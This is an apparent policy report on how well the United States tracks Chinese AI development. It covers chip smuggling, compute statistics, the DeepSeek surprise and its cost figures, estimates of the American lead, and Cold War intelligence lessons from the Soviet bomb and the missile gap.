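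Smuggling makes the total much less certain. In 2025 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand restricted AI chips into China during 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. That July Bloomberg found Chinese plans for some three dozen data centres in the western deserts that would use more than 115,000 Nvidia chips in total. American officials familiar with the matter told Bloomberg they thought the whole country had about 25,000 restricted chips. The plans may call for more chips than China can get, so they do not prove the officials wrong. But the think tank's middle estimate for smuggling in 2024 alone is more than five times the officials' figure for the whole country.

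Court cases reveal a little about chip smuggling. In December 2025 the Justice Department announced that it had broken up a network that had exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips. Such cases show that smuggling is profitable and organised, but nobody knows what share of it investigators catch.

Estimates of China's own chip production also vary. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei would make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year, while some private analysts expected several times as many. Physical inspection has helped. In 2024 the Canadian firm TechInsights took apart a Huawei AI processor and found a chip made by TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer that American rules had barred from supplying Huawei. An intermediary had ordered the chips, perhaps more than two million.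 The US government learned of the order after most of the chips had been made.

Chinese labs also rent chips abroad, where they can use ones that Nvidia isn't allowed to sell in China. American analysts should find these chips easier to track than a cluster in Inner Mongolia, because the companies renting them out are often foreign ones that buy from American suppliers and want to keep doing so. China's draft export rules could also change this. The Standard reports that researchers at the big labs have asked whether they can still train their best models on foreign-owned servers. If they can't, some of that work will move back to China.

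### What does 1,882 exaflops mean?

China publishes national totals for computing power, and its official figure for 2026 is 1,882 exaflops. Taken at face value, that is about a thousand times the score of El Capitan, the American machine that led the November 2025 Top500 list of the world's fastest supercomputers with about 1.8 exaflops.

The two figures measure different things. A Top500 score is the speed one machine reached when solving a huge set of equations with 64-bit numbers. Weather forecasters and weapons designers need that precision. AI training mostly uses numbers of 16 bits or fewer, which chips process much faster. An H100 can perform about 15 times as many 16-bit operations per second as 64-bit ones. The Chinese total is the combined theoretical speed of the chips in many data centres, and Chinese statistics on AI computing normally count 16-bit operations. If this total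 does too, 1,882 exaflops is equivalent to about 1.9 million H100s.

Those chips are spread across hundreds of sites, many are weaker than an H100, and a lab cannot easily combine them for one training run. The total also includes the idle capacity that Chinese media complained about in 2025.

Independent counts suggest that the building boom, at least, is real. *China's AI Infrastructure Surge* (2025), by the intelligence company Strider and the Washington research group SCSP, uses Chinese public sources to identify AI data centres announced before March 2025. It lists 207 under Chinese ownership, of which 106 were operating and 101 had only been announced. The 184 whose capacity could be counted total more than 750 exaflops. The government's target for 2025 was 300 exaflops of computing of all kinds, including 105 for AI, and it reported a total of 246 in June 2024. Part of the jump from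 246 to 1,882 may come from a change of units, because earlier Chinese totals counted 32-bit operations, and an analyst who missed that would overestimate how fast Chinese compute had grown.

The Top500 has become nearly useless for tracking China's supercomputers. Owners enter their machines voluntarily, and the number of Chinese entries fell from more than 220 in late 2019 to fewer than 50 by mid-2025. Specialists suspect that Chinese centres were afraid of American sanctions, since Washington had put several Chinese supercomputing organisations on its trade blacklist. Even if Chinese centres had kept entering their machines, the list would have left out most of the important AI clusters, because most American companies do not enter theirs either.

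### Could China hide a data centre?

We cannot calculate the odds of detecting a hidden AI data centre from past cases, because no state is publicly known to have been caught hiding a large one. The nearest thing to a detection rate comes from sites that nobody was hiding. An analyst at a Chinese government-affiliated institute counted more than 250 AI data centres built or under construction by mid-2024. Strider and SCSP found 207 several months later, at most about 83 per cent of the analyst's count. The two counts may have used different definitions, and Strider looked only for centres that someone had announced. A deliberately hidden site would presumably be harder to find, but we cannot tell from these numbers how much harder.

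Satellite analysts have had striking successes in China. In 2021, researchers in California used commercial satellite images to find about 120 missile silos under construction in the desert near Yumen. The silos were laid out in a regular grid, each under a dome-shaped shelter, which made the site hard to mistake for anything else. North Korea's uranium enrichment plant at Yongbyon was harder to detect because its roughly 2,000 centrifuges were installed in an existing building. Although Yongbyon was among the most closely watched nuclear sites in the world, outsiders had no confirmation of the plant until November 2010, when the North Koreans showed it to Siegfried Hecker, a visiting American scientist. A data centre in a converted factory would also be harder to identify than the silos, since it too would be inside an existing building.

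False alarms are the other difficulty. Suppose American analysts had a method that picked out 90 per cent of hidden data centres and wrongly flagged only 1 per cent of ordinary factories. If they applied it to 10,000 large Chinese factories, one of which concealed a data centre, they would get about 100 false alarms and would probably have the right building on the list. They would then need other evidence, such as heat, deliveries or an informant, to identify it. Epoch AI uses local permits and blueprints to narrow down American sites. Chinese local governments publish some tenders and environmental approvals, but they would not publish them for a secret project.

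### Who works at DeepSeek?

The United States can learn about the people who build Chinese models from the papers they sign. *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (Zegart and Johnston, 2025) examines the five main papers that DeepSeek published from January 2024 to February 2025. Amy Zegart, a political scientist at Stanford University's Hoover Institution who studies American intelligence, wrote it with Emerson Johnston. They looked up the papers' 223 authors in OpenAlex, a free catalogue of research, and traced where each had studied and worked.

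Affiliations could be established for 201 of the contributors to five DeepSeek papers. Of these, 111 had never studied or worked outside China, and 49 had spent time at an American institution, most of them for a single year. Thirty-one people had contributed to all five papers. The author lists also showed how DeepSeek divided its staff. For V3, it credited 148 people in research and engineering, 30 in data annotation and 17 in business and compliance. An intelligence service could use this information to decide whom to watch or approach, and a similar list of Soviet weapons designers would have been very valuable.

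Some of the individual career histories look doubtful, however. Zegart and Johnston list DeepSeek authors as currently working at Boston Children's Hospital and the drug company Otsuka, and they describe Liang Wenfeng, the company's founder, as having moved repeatedly between China and the United States. Liang is generally reported to have studied at Zhejiang University and made his career in China. The most likely explanation is that OpenAlex has merged different people with the same name, a common problem with Chinese names written in the Latin alphabet. Such errors would inflate the number of researchers with American experience, so correcting them would probably strengthen the main finding, that DeepSeek's talent is mostly homegrown. They would matter more to an intelligence officer who used the data to find a particular researcher and could approach the wrong person.

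Author lists can also hint at changes at a lab. DeepSeek has marked the names of contributors who have left the company, so a reader who compares successive papers can see who has gone, but not where they went. A lab that wanted to conceal a new project could stop printing the names.

### What can American spies find out?

The New York Times reported in 2017 that China had killed or imprisoned 18 to 20 of the CIA's sources between late 2010 and the end of 2012, killing at least a dozen. Foreign Policy later put the number executed at about 30. Investigators disagreed over whether a traitor had betrayed the sources or Chinese hackers had broken into the system the CIA used to communicate with them. Jerry Chun Shing Lee, a former CIA officer, pleaded guilty in 2019 to conspiring to spy for China, but prosecutors did not publicly link him to the deaths. The published accounts of these losses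 may discourage people in China from working for the CIA today.

The CIA has been trying to rebuild. It set up a China Mission Center in 2021, and William Burns, its director at the time, wrote in early 2024 that the share of its budget spent on China had more than doubled in two years. In October 2024 it posted instructions in Mandarin on how to contact it safely. In May 2025 it released two Mandarin videos aimed at Communist Party officials who feared being purged, and in February 2026 it released another for military officers. Public appeals reach many people cheaply, but they suggest that the CIA finds it hard to meet potential sources in person. None of these appeals was aimed at AI engineers, who know most about the labs' unreleased models.

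The United States could also hack Chinese labs, which requires no contact with their staff. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden showed that the NSA had broken into the network at Huawei's headquarters in Shenzhen and copied employees' emails and the source code of its products. A similar operation against DeepSeek or Moonshot would reveal much that the United States cannot learn from downloading their models. The labs are young and have grown quickly, and their security may be no better than that of their American rivals, although Chinese intelligence can help protect them.

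In July 2025 the Trump administration's AI Action Plan told the intelligence agencies to work with CAISI, the Energy Department and the White House to prioritise, collect and distribute intelligence on foreign frontier AI projects that might affect national security. The public has seen few results beyond the accusations over distillation, in which officials claimed to know which restricted servers Moonshot had bought. These public results are a poor guide to how much intelligence the agencies have. People outside the government learned of the Huawei operation only because of Snowden, when it was already several years old.

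## How accurately has each side judged the other?

In January 2025 the Chinese lab DeepSeek surprised most officials in Washington, even though it had published its methods and released its models, and its founder had twice explained his plans to a Chinese business outlet. The episode is the best public test so far of whether American officials draw the right conclusions from what they can see.

### The DeepSeek surprise

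DeepSeek released its V3 model in late December 2024 and R1, a reasoning model built on V3, on 20 January 2025. R1 roughly matched OpenAI's o1 on published tests at a much lower price. A week later, Nvidia lost $589 billion in market value in one day (Mok, *Taking Stock of the DeepSeek Shock*). President Trump called DeepSeek's rise "a wake-up call for our industries" (Fortune, 2025).

Anyone who read Chinese could have followed DeepSeek from the start. Liang Wenfeng announced the company in May 2023, in an interview with 暗涌Waves translated as *The Madness of High-Flyer* (2023). *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) notes that in January 2024 DeepSeek published its version of mixture-of-experts, a design that saves computing by using only part of a model for each token. In May 2024 it released V2 at about a seventieth of the price of GPT-4 Turbo, and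 ByteDance, Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent cut their prices in response.

Some Americans were impressed at the time. The chief analyst at SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies chips and AI, thought the V2 paper might be the best of the year. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, predicted that Chinese models would become as much of a force as Chinese drones and electric cars. Both remarks appear in the introduction to Liang's second interview, from July 2024. ChinaTalk's *Deepseek* translated the interview into English after DeepSeek had shown a preview of R1. ChinaTalk called DeepSeek "the Chinese AI lab to watch". ArnoldIT's *Chinese AI Lab Deepseek Grinds Ahead…Allegedly* (2024) summarised the translation on 31 December.

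Computer scientists had noticed DeepSeek too. Amy Zegart, who later studied the company's researchers, told a Hoover Institution (2025) podcast about a meeting at Stanford's AI institute a couple of weeks after the news broke. None of the AI faculty there were surprised, she said, because they had been following DeepSeek for a couple of years. Her host, the China scholar Elizabeth Economy, had been at a similar meeting in southern California. The people from AI companies had been tracking DeepSeek, but Economy and some of the other China specialists were surprised.

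DeepSeek was not especially well known in China either. Schneider, Zhang and colleagues write in *DeepSeek* (2025) that China's AI community rarely mentioned the company before December 2024. That is hard to reconcile with the price war the company had started in May of that year, but it suggests that even people much closer to DeepSeek underrated it.

Senior policymakers from both the Biden and Trump administrations said they were surprised by DeepSeek, according to *Lessons for U.S. Intelligence from the 'DeepSeek Surprise'*, an opinion article on the national security site The Cipher Brief. Katrina Mulligan, who handles OpenAI's relations with the military and intelligence agencies, later called the episode a "jarring moment" for her company, its competitors and the government.

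### Secrecy, attention or analysis?

Secrecy explains little of this. DeepSeek withheld its training data and probably understated how many chips it had, but an analyst needed neither the data nor an accurate chip count to see that a Chinese lab was making original advances and closing in on the best American models.

*Lessons for U.S. Intelligence* puts more weight on attention. American agencies still devote most of their collection and analysis to traditional security threats. Their analysts also face onerous hurdles before contacting American companies, because the agencies treat such conversations as foreign intelligence collection. If that is right, the people at Economy's meeting could have warned the government, but its rules discouraged analysts from asking them.

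The article's list of missed clues benefits from hindsight. It includes admiring profiles in the Chinese press, a large office and generous computing vouchers from the city of Hangzhou. China had hundreds of registered AI services by the end of 2024, and many of their developers must have had offices, subsidies and good press too. The V2 paper and the model's price were much better clues, but recognizing their significance took some technical knowledge.

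Analysis also failed. Mulligan said that before OpenAI released its first reasoning model, her team told senior officials, including some on the National Security Council, that the company believed it was four to six months ahead of its competition. DeepSeek, a Chinese lab, caught up five months later, according to The Washington Times (2025). The estimate of the lead was good, but the officials were still surprised because they, like OpenAI, had assumed that the first competitor to catch up would be American.

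The assumption arose partly because American companies could afford far more computing and Washington had restricted sales of the best chips to China. CSIS's *DeepSeek’s Latest Breakthrough Is Redefining AI Race* describes a conventional belief that these advantages were decisive. Jennifer Ewbank, a former deputy director of the CIA, told The Cipher Brief that many national security officials still saw China as a "smash-and-grab" operation that stole ideas and had few of its own. An analyst who believed this could read the V2 paper and miss its importance.

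Some officials kept misreading China after the shock. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, claimed that DeepSeek's success vindicated Trump's decision to rescind Biden's AI safety rules because, he said, China had imposed nothing similar on its companies. Fortune pointed out that China had recently adopted and published extensive rules of its own. Rick Ledgett, a former deputy director of the NSA, told The Cipher Brief that "China is in charge of this", but gave only general reasons. Yet in 2026 Chinese regulators had to visit DeepSeek's offices to learn how it handled customers' data.

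This evidence does not establish what the agencies knew in January 2025. Some Pentagon employees had reportedly used DeepSeek's chatbot as early as autumn 2024. The agencies may have written warnings that nobody read, or that only the outgoing administration had read, since Trump took office the day R1 came out. Zegart says the CIA was surprised but does not say how she knows. Chip Usher of the Special Competitive Studies Project, which helped map China's data centres, told The Cipher Brief that the agencies had probably failed to spot DeepSeek, but he called this a guess and had not seen their reports. He was also arguing for more spending on economic and technological intelligence.

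Politics also influenced the public statements. Trump's press secretary said that the Biden administration "sat on its hands" while China developed its AI, but Axios' *White House "looking into" national security implications of DeepSeek's AI* (2025) notes that Biden had repeatedly restricted China's access to chips.

A year later the US government was at least watching DeepSeek more closely. In February 2026 a senior official told Reuters, in a report carried by Deccan Herald, that DeepSeek had trained its upcoming model on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which it was not supposed to have. The official would not say how the government knew this, but expected DeepSeek to remove technical traces of the chips.

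### The $5.6 million model

Americans also misjudged what DeepSeek's achievement had cost. The company's report on V3 gave a figure of $5.576 million. DeepSeek had used 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips for a total of 2.788 million chip-hours, and it assumed a rental price of $2 an hour:

2.788 million × $2 = $5.576 million.

Outsiders could check whether the reported hours were plausible. V3's published size and training data imply about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. Dividing that by 2.788 million chip-hours, or about 10^10 chip-seconds, gives about 330 trillion operations a second for each chip. That is about a third of an H800's rated speed with 16-bit numbers, which a well-run training job often achieves. The calculation shows that the published figures are consistent with one another, but it cannot prove that DeepSeek reported its hours or data honestly.

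Readers misinterpreted DeepSeek's cost figure. DeepSeek's report said that the figure excluded earlier research and experiments, and it also left out the price of buying chips, but many people compared it with the billions that American companies were spending on data centres. News reports also gave it as the cost of R1, a different model. Fortune, for example, reported that DeepSeek had made R1 for under $6 million, 3 to 5 per cent of what OpenAI had reportedly spent on o1.

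Objections followed within days, including from Alexandr Wang, who would soon co-author *Superintelligence Strategy*. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called the claim "exaggerated and a little bit misleading" because it seemed to cover only the final round of training (Fortune). In a post, Sacks cited a SemiAnalysis estimate that DeepSeek had spent over $1 billion on its computing cluster (quoted in Fox Business, *Trump's AI czar flags report questioning DeepSeek's cost of developing AI models*). That figure was not the cost of V3 either, because a lab can use the same cluster for many models.

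Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, offered a fairer comparison. He disclosed that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost "a few $10M's to train", and that Anthropic had trained it 9 to 12 months before V3. According to Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, Amodei concluded that V3 fitted the usual fall in training costs and was news because a Chinese company had got there first. Amodei was using the episode to argue for tighter chip controls, but his comparison is sound. V3 was several times cheaper to train than a good American model from the previous year, which is impressive but much less alarming than the headlines suggested.

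The official objection of September 2026 concerns costs that DeepSeek avoided. American agencies had by then accused it of distilling American models to train V3 and R1. PJ Media's *China’s $5.6 Million AI Miracle Just Got a Lot Less Miraculous* (2026) quotes them as writing that distillation lets Chinese companies close the gap "without expending high research and development costs". DeepSeek had said a year earlier that V3's training data included answers written by OpenAI's models, but only because its crawlers had collected them from the web. If the agencies are right, the $5.6 million figure could be accurate for V3's final training and still be a poor guide to what a lab would pay to reach that level without American models to copy.

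In 2025 CAISI found that DeepSeek's models cost more to use than a comparable American one. By then, the belief that Chinese AI was far cheaper had influenced investors and officials for most of a year.

### Estimates of the American lead

Several well-placed people have put a number on the American lead.

| Date | Who | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Eric Schmidt, co-author of *Superintelligence Strategy* | Two to three years |
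| July 2024 | Liang Wenfeng, citing a common view in China | One to two years |
| Before o1's release in September 2024 | OpenAI, to US officials | Four to six months over its competitors |
| June 2025 | David Sacks | Three to six months |
| June 2026 | Tang Jie, co-founder of Z.AI | A Chinese equal to Claude Mythos Preview by the end of 2026 |

Epoch AI later calculated that between 2023 and the end of 2025 the best Chinese models trailed the best American ones by seven months on average, with a range of 4 to 14 months. Schmidt's estimate was longer than any gap Epoch found. The low end of Liang's estimate falls within Epoch's range, and OpenAI's and Sacks's estimates are close to the average or slightly below it. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, so Tang's forecast implies a lag of under nine months. That lag is longer than Epoch's October estimate of the gap in hacking,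 and the forecast can soon be tested.

Schmidt's estimate, the earliest American one in the table, is the least accurate, but the comparison is a little unfair to him. In early 2024 Chinese labs were still catching up with GPT-4, released in March 2023, and the gap then shrank quickly. An official who still relied on his estimate at the end of the year would have been badly out of date. In the July interview Liang was more precise about the gap than any of the Americans. He thought the best Chinese labs needed twice the computing power for the same result because their model designs and training methods were weaker, and that their less efficient use of data doubled this again, to four times. DeepSeek was trying to reduce that figure.

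After DeepSeek released R1, some Americans overcorrected. Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official, said in a talk, *DoD & AGI Preparedness*, that Chinese breakthroughs had "erased our lead". But his next sentence implied that the US was still ahead, since he said DeepSeek's models matched American capabilities "from merely months ago". Goldstein and Salib (2025) gave a more careful account that March in *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race*. They wrote that R1 had matched only OpenAI's second-best model, because OpenAI had announced o3 a few weeks earlier, so the best Chinese model was still a generation behind. MeriTalk reports that in CAISI's 2025 tests, DeepSeek's latest model was 20 per cent behind the best American one at solving tasks.

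The people who give these estimates are usually arguing for a policy. Sacks wanted America to sell its technology more freely, and Amodei wanted it to sell fewer chips to China. Five estimates are also far too few to show that American judgment has improved, especially since the later speakers could consult better measurements.

### How China has read American AI

There is less public evidence of how accurately China has judged American AI progress, because officials in Beijing rarely discuss intelligence failures in public and no former spy chiefs give interviews about them. The best evidence is how Chinese companies and leaders reacted to American AI releases.

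ChatGPT surprised Chinese companies in November 2022, although they had followed OpenAI's work for years. OpenAI described GPT-3 in a 2020 paper, and a year later the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence announced Wu Dao 2.0, a model with ten times as many parameters. In March 2022, OpenAI published the main method behind ChatGPT, which uses people's ratings to train a model to give helpful answers, but no Chinese company turned it into a comparable product before OpenAI did. Baidu presented its competitor, Ernie Bot, in March 2023 with a recorded demonstration, and Baidu's shares fell. Chinese labs had probably paid too much attention to the size of GPT-3 and too little to what would make a model useful. Google made a similar mistake with far more inside knowledge of the field, so this is weak evidence about China in particular.

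Chinese officials understood quite quickly that China was behind. In February 2023 the science minister, Wang Zhigang, compared ChatGPT to football, in which everyone dribbles and shoots but few play as well as Messi. Two months later the Politburo, the party's top leadership body, called for attention to artificial general intelligence (AGI) and its risks. AGI means AI that can match people across most intellectual work.

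Beijing's response to Claude Mythos Preview in 2026 is harder to interpret. Fear of the model's hacking ability led the White House to start vetting frontier models before release. According to ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*, Z.AI released GLM-5.2 and Moonshot released Kimi K3 over the following months with no sign that Beijing had scrutinized either model closely. In June a senior Chinese planning official promised to "manage and control risks", and in July Xi said that AI must always remain under human control. In British and American tests, both Chinese models were weaker at hacking than Mythos, and regulators may have left them alone because they knew this. Or the regulators may not have tested the models for hacking at all.

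The four ChinaTalk writers who gave odds disagreed about what Beijing would do once a Chinese lab matched Mythos. One gave a 10 per cent chance that the state would keep such a model secret, and another gave 45 per cent. They follow the same speeches and regulations for a living, so most of the disagreement must come from how they interpret Chinese leaders.

### Does Beijing expect superintelligence?

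Oscar Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, argues that China might follow American work closely and still be caught unprepared. He thinks Chinese spies are competent and American labs too poorly secured to keep them out. But he thinks influential people in China are more likely than Americans to doubt that large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT and Claude, will lead to superintelligence. If they are wrong, China may be working on other designs when an American lab succeeds. Delaney adds that tracking a technology by espionage is much easier than predicting what an unprecedented one will do. He estimates a chance of about 70 per cent that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence.

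Chinese opinion is divided. Hannas, Chang and colleagues at CSET reported in January 2025 that many prominent Chinese scientists doubted that language models could reach general intelligence. Zhu Songchun, who heads a state-backed institute in Beijing, is one of the best-known doubters. But executives at the leading labs often sound like their American counterparts. Liang told his interviewer in 2024 that "our destination is AGI". Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in September 2025 that AGI was certain to arrive and that superintelligence was the ultimate goal.

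China's leaders have been less explicit. The government's main AI plan, issued in August 2025, sets targets for how widely people and companies should use AI, which suggests that officials see AI mainly as a tool for economic growth. They may expect more from AI than they say. The travel restrictions on leading researchers show that they regard the field as strategically important, but those restrictions would make sense even if they expected AI to be only a valuable industry.

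Americans have to guess at these beliefs too. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build AGI its top recommendation. If Chinese leaders did not expect AGI from current methods, the commission was proposing a race against a government that was not racing to build it. Beijing would have had to judge whether the proposal reflected American policy or only the commission's views.

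In September 2026, Anthropic announced how much of its research Claude led. A Chinese official who thought language models were a dead end would have seen a company making its engineers more productive, while a colleague who expected the models to lead to superintelligence might have concluded that an intelligence recursion was close.

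## What happened when an open state faced a closed one in the Cold War?

During the Cold War, Soviet officials could learn a great deal about American forces from newspapers, budgets and congressional hearings. American officials had few sources on Soviet forces, and at different times underestimated and overestimated them. They expected the first Soviet atomic bomb nearly four years later than it came, and a decade later they expected far more long-range missiles than the Soviet Union built. Historians can check these forecasts against declassified records, but nobody can yet do the same for secret forecasts about Chinese AI.

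### The first Soviet bomb

Soviet agents infiltrated the Manhattan Project, which built the American atomic bomb, even though it was one of the most closely guarded programmes of the Second World War. In June 1945 Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory, gave a Soviet courier a detailed description of the plutonium bomb that the United States would test the following month. Theodore Hall, a younger physicist there, separately reported that the bomb used explosives to squeeze a ball of plutonium until it was dense enough to blow up. The first Soviet bomb followed this design closely. Burr (2009), who edits declassified documents for the National Security Archive, writes that spying saved the Soviets a year or two.

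Public information also helped the Soviet Union. Hiroshima proved that the bomb worked, and within days the American government published a general account of how it had made one. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) calls Soviet certainty that a bomb was possible an "incalculable" advantage.

American forecasts of the first Soviet atomic bomb got worse as analysts revised them. In October 1946 they expected a bomb between 1950 and 1953. By July 1948 they thought mid-1950 was the earliest possible date and mid-1953 the most probable. The CIA repeated that estimate on 24 August 1949, five days before the first Soviet test. According to War on the Rocks' *(W)Archives*, General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, had predicted that the Soviets would need 20 years, and President Truman thought they would never build a bomb.

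Soviet secrecy was only partly to blame. Prewar geological surveys had convinced the analysts that the Soviet Union lacked good uranium ore. Then a source at a chemical plant in Bitterfeld, in Soviet-occupied Germany, reported that it was shipping 30 tons of very pure calcium a month, while the whole United States made 3 to 5 tons a year. Calcium that pure is useful for extracting uranium metal, and the analysts calculated that the Soviets could be making up to 60 tons of the metal a month. That would have required more ore than the surveys suggested the Soviets had, but the analysts continued to trust the surveys. The Soviets were mining deposits in the Urals that Western intelligence didn't know about.

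Steury notes that until at least 1950 the analysts also assumed Moscow had gained nothing from spying on the Manhattan Project. To judge Soviet progress, they needed to know what the Soviets had stolen, and they didn't. An American lab that can't tell whether anyone has copied its research has the same difficulty judging its rivals' progress.

The United States did detect the test quickly. On 3 September 1949, an American weather plane flying from Japan to Alaska picked up radioactive particles on its filters. The detection system had produced 111 earlier alerts, all with natural causes. Further flights and rainwater samples confirmed that the Soviets had exploded a plutonium bomb in the last days of August. On 20 September, with this work almost complete, another CIA office was still predicting that the first Soviet bomb would come in mid-1953. Truman announced the test three days later.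 The detection network had been operating routinely only since that spring, so the United States might have missed a test a year earlier.

### More cautious, or simply faster?

Inside knowledge of the American bomb seems to have sped up the Soviet bomb programme, but there is little sign that it made Stalin more careful. He set up a crash programme two weeks after Hiroshima. Fuchs had reported how much uranium and plutonium American plants were producing, from which Soviet scientists could estimate the number of American bombs. The United States had only about 50 when Stalin blockaded West Berlin in June 1948, and if he knew this, it may have encouraged him. He did avoid shooting down the American planes that supplied the city, but he could have known without spies that a war with the United States would be dangerous.

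Stalin had wanted to keep his bomb secret so that the Americans would not speed up their work. Burr writes that Soviet leaders were probably stunned by Truman's announcement, because they did not know that the Americans could detect a test. The Americans did speed up. Truman ordered work on the hydrogen bomb in January 1950, and that April his advisers proposed a huge military build-up in a report known as NSC 68. Having an atomic bomb also made Stalin more willing to back North Korea's invasion of the South, although the communist victory in China and the withdrawal of American troops from Korea gave him other reasons.

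Some Americans wanted to attack before the Soviet arsenal grew. In August 1950 the navy secretary, Francis Matthews, publicly suggested starting a war to compel peace, and the administration disowned his speech. A week later the air force suspended General Orvil Anderson, the head of its war college, after he told a reporter that he could destroy the Soviet Union's atomic sites in a week if ordered to. NSC 68 rejected preventive war as repugnant to Americans and unlikely to work, since Soviet armies could still overrun most of Europe and Asia after an atomic attack. In September 1953 President Eisenhower wrote to his secretary of state that the United States might have to consider whether its duty to future generations required it to start a war at the best moment. In January 1955 he approved a policy that ruled out preventive war.

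Officials at the highest level therefore considered preventive war, but no president adopted it. The mistaken forecast that the Soviets would get the bomb in 1953 may have helped keep the peace. Officials who feared a Soviet bomb thought they had years to decide what to do, and by the time they learned otherwise, the Soviets already had one.

### Open Skies

At an air show in Moscow on 13 July 1955, American military attachés counted 28 new long-range bombers, which they called Bisons. Air force analysts assumed that about twice as many existed, and the following year American intelligence predicted a Soviet fleet of 500 bombers able to reach the United States. Eight days after the show, at a summit in Geneva, Eisenhower proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union exchange plans of their military installations and let each other's aircraft photograph them, a proposal that became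 known as Open Skies.

Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet party leader, dismissed the Open Skies proposal as a way to spy. The exchange would indeed have been unequal, because the Soviets could already find much of what they wanted in American publications, whereas the Americans would have seen most Soviet bases for the first time. Soviet negotiators also objected that the proposal offered inspection without disarmament and left out American bases in other countries. Khrushchev's son Sergei later said that his father also feared the Americans would discover how weak the Soviet Union was and be tempted to attack.

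Eisenhower later said he had never expected the Soviets to agree. He had approved the U-2, a spy plane that could fly above Soviet fighters, eight months before he made the offer.

CIA economists challenged the bomber forecast after studying the numbers painted on the Bisons' tails. They saw numbers ending in 10 to 14 and 20 to 24, but none ending in 15 to 19. The factory was evidently building the planes in batches of five, whereas the air force had assumed ten. The air force rejected this, and the dispute lasted until Soviet successes with rockets in 1957 persuaded both it and the CIA that Moscow had chosen missiles over bombers. Fred Kaplan tells this story in a chapter that two former CIA analysts reprint in their study of the missile gap (Bird and Bird, in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*). He adds that air force analysts then reused the forecast's figure of 500 for missiles.

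### The missile gap

The Soviet Union announced its first successful test of an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) in August 1957 and launched Sputnik, the first satellite, that October. According to David (2020), the United States had missed nearly every important Soviet missile advance up to then, so its analysts had good reason to fear missing another. Khrushchev encouraged this fear by declaring in February 1959 that the Soviet Union was mass-producing ICBMs, and CIA analysts accepted his claim as fact.

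The forecast that American intelligence agencies agreed in February 1960 appears below, with the number of launchers that analysts later concluded the Soviets had.

| | Mid-1960 | Mid-1961 | Mid-1962 | Mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint forecast | 35 | 140–200 | 250–350 | 350–450 |
| Air force forecast | 35 | 185 | 385 | 640 |
| Actual launchers | 4 | 4 | 38 | 91 |

The air force wanted money for its own bombers and missiles, and its forecasts of Soviet ICBMs were the highest. Senator Stuart Symington, who accused the CIA of underestimating the threat, got his information from an executive at Convair, which made American ICBMs. But self-interest doesn't fully explain the error, because the army and navy stood to lose from a larger air force budget and in August 1960 still expected about 50 Soviet ICBMs by mid-1961.

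The analysts had good evidence about how the missile worked but little about how many the Soviets would deploy. Radar and intercepted signals gave them the missile's range and rough weight. Sherman Kent, who oversaw the national estimates, was confident that they had detected almost every successful launch (Kent (1961), in *History of the 'Missile Gap'*). But the analysts could not see that Soviet leaders had decided in about 1958 to build only a few of their first ICBM, which was too cumbersome to deploy widely, and wait for a better one.

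Some analysts noticed that the expected signs of a large Soviet missile force were missing. The CIA's Roland Inlow calculated that 500 ICBMs would require up to 500,000 construction workers, and nobody had found those workers. Dan Hendrycks similarly argues that a crash AI programme would be too large to hide. Inlow was right about the missiles, but the air force could always answer that the Americans had not looked in the right places.

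The U-2 photographed the main Soviet test sites, but it could not settle the argument because its 24 flights over the Soviet Union missed most of the places that might have held missiles. Eisenhower also stopped the flights for 16 months because he did not want to provoke Moscow. On 1 May 1960 the Soviets shot down a U-2 on its way to photograph Plesetsk, a suspected missile base, and the overflights ended.

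That August, a Corona satellite returned more usable photographs of the Soviet Union than all the U-2 flights together. The satellite's photographs were less sharp, but the Americans needed wide coverage to show where there were no missiles. Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for the CIA and the British, reported in spring 1961 that Khrushchev was bluffing, though the CIA would not rely on his word alone. By September the satellites had covered more than half of the areas where ICBMs were most likely to be. The new estimate, later published by the State Department as *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), put the Soviet force at 10 to 25 launchers.

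Satellites also improved the forecasts. The same estimate predicted 75 to 125 launchers by mid-1963, and the real number was 91. A launch site took around 18 months or more to build, so analysts who could see the construction knew roughly what the Soviets would have nearly two years later. The air force dissented again and predicted 250.

### What the bluff cost

Khrushchev's secrecy and boasting helped produce a much larger American arsenal. After Sputnik, the United States started or accelerated about a dozen programmes for attacking the Soviet Union. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the missile gap in 1960 and sped up missile production once in office. In 1967 Robert McNamara, defence secretary under Kennedy and then Lyndon Johnson, said that the country would not have needed so many weapons if it had known more about Soviet plans. Soviet secrecy explains only part of this buildup, since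 Kennedy's administration settled on about 1,000 Minuteman missiles after it knew that the gap favoured the United States. Some White House advisers thought fewer would be enough, but McNamara doubted that Congress would accept fewer.

Kennedy's officials then exposed the bluff. On 21 October 1961 Roswell Gilpatric, McNamara's deputy, said in a speech that the United States could hit back after a surprise attack with at least as much force as the Soviets could deliver by striking first. He later explained that the speech was partly aimed at Moscow, which was threatening Western access to Berlin (American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Roswell Gilpatric* (1986)). The speech cannot have caused Khrushchev to drop his deadline for a Berlin settlement, because he had dropped it four days earlier.

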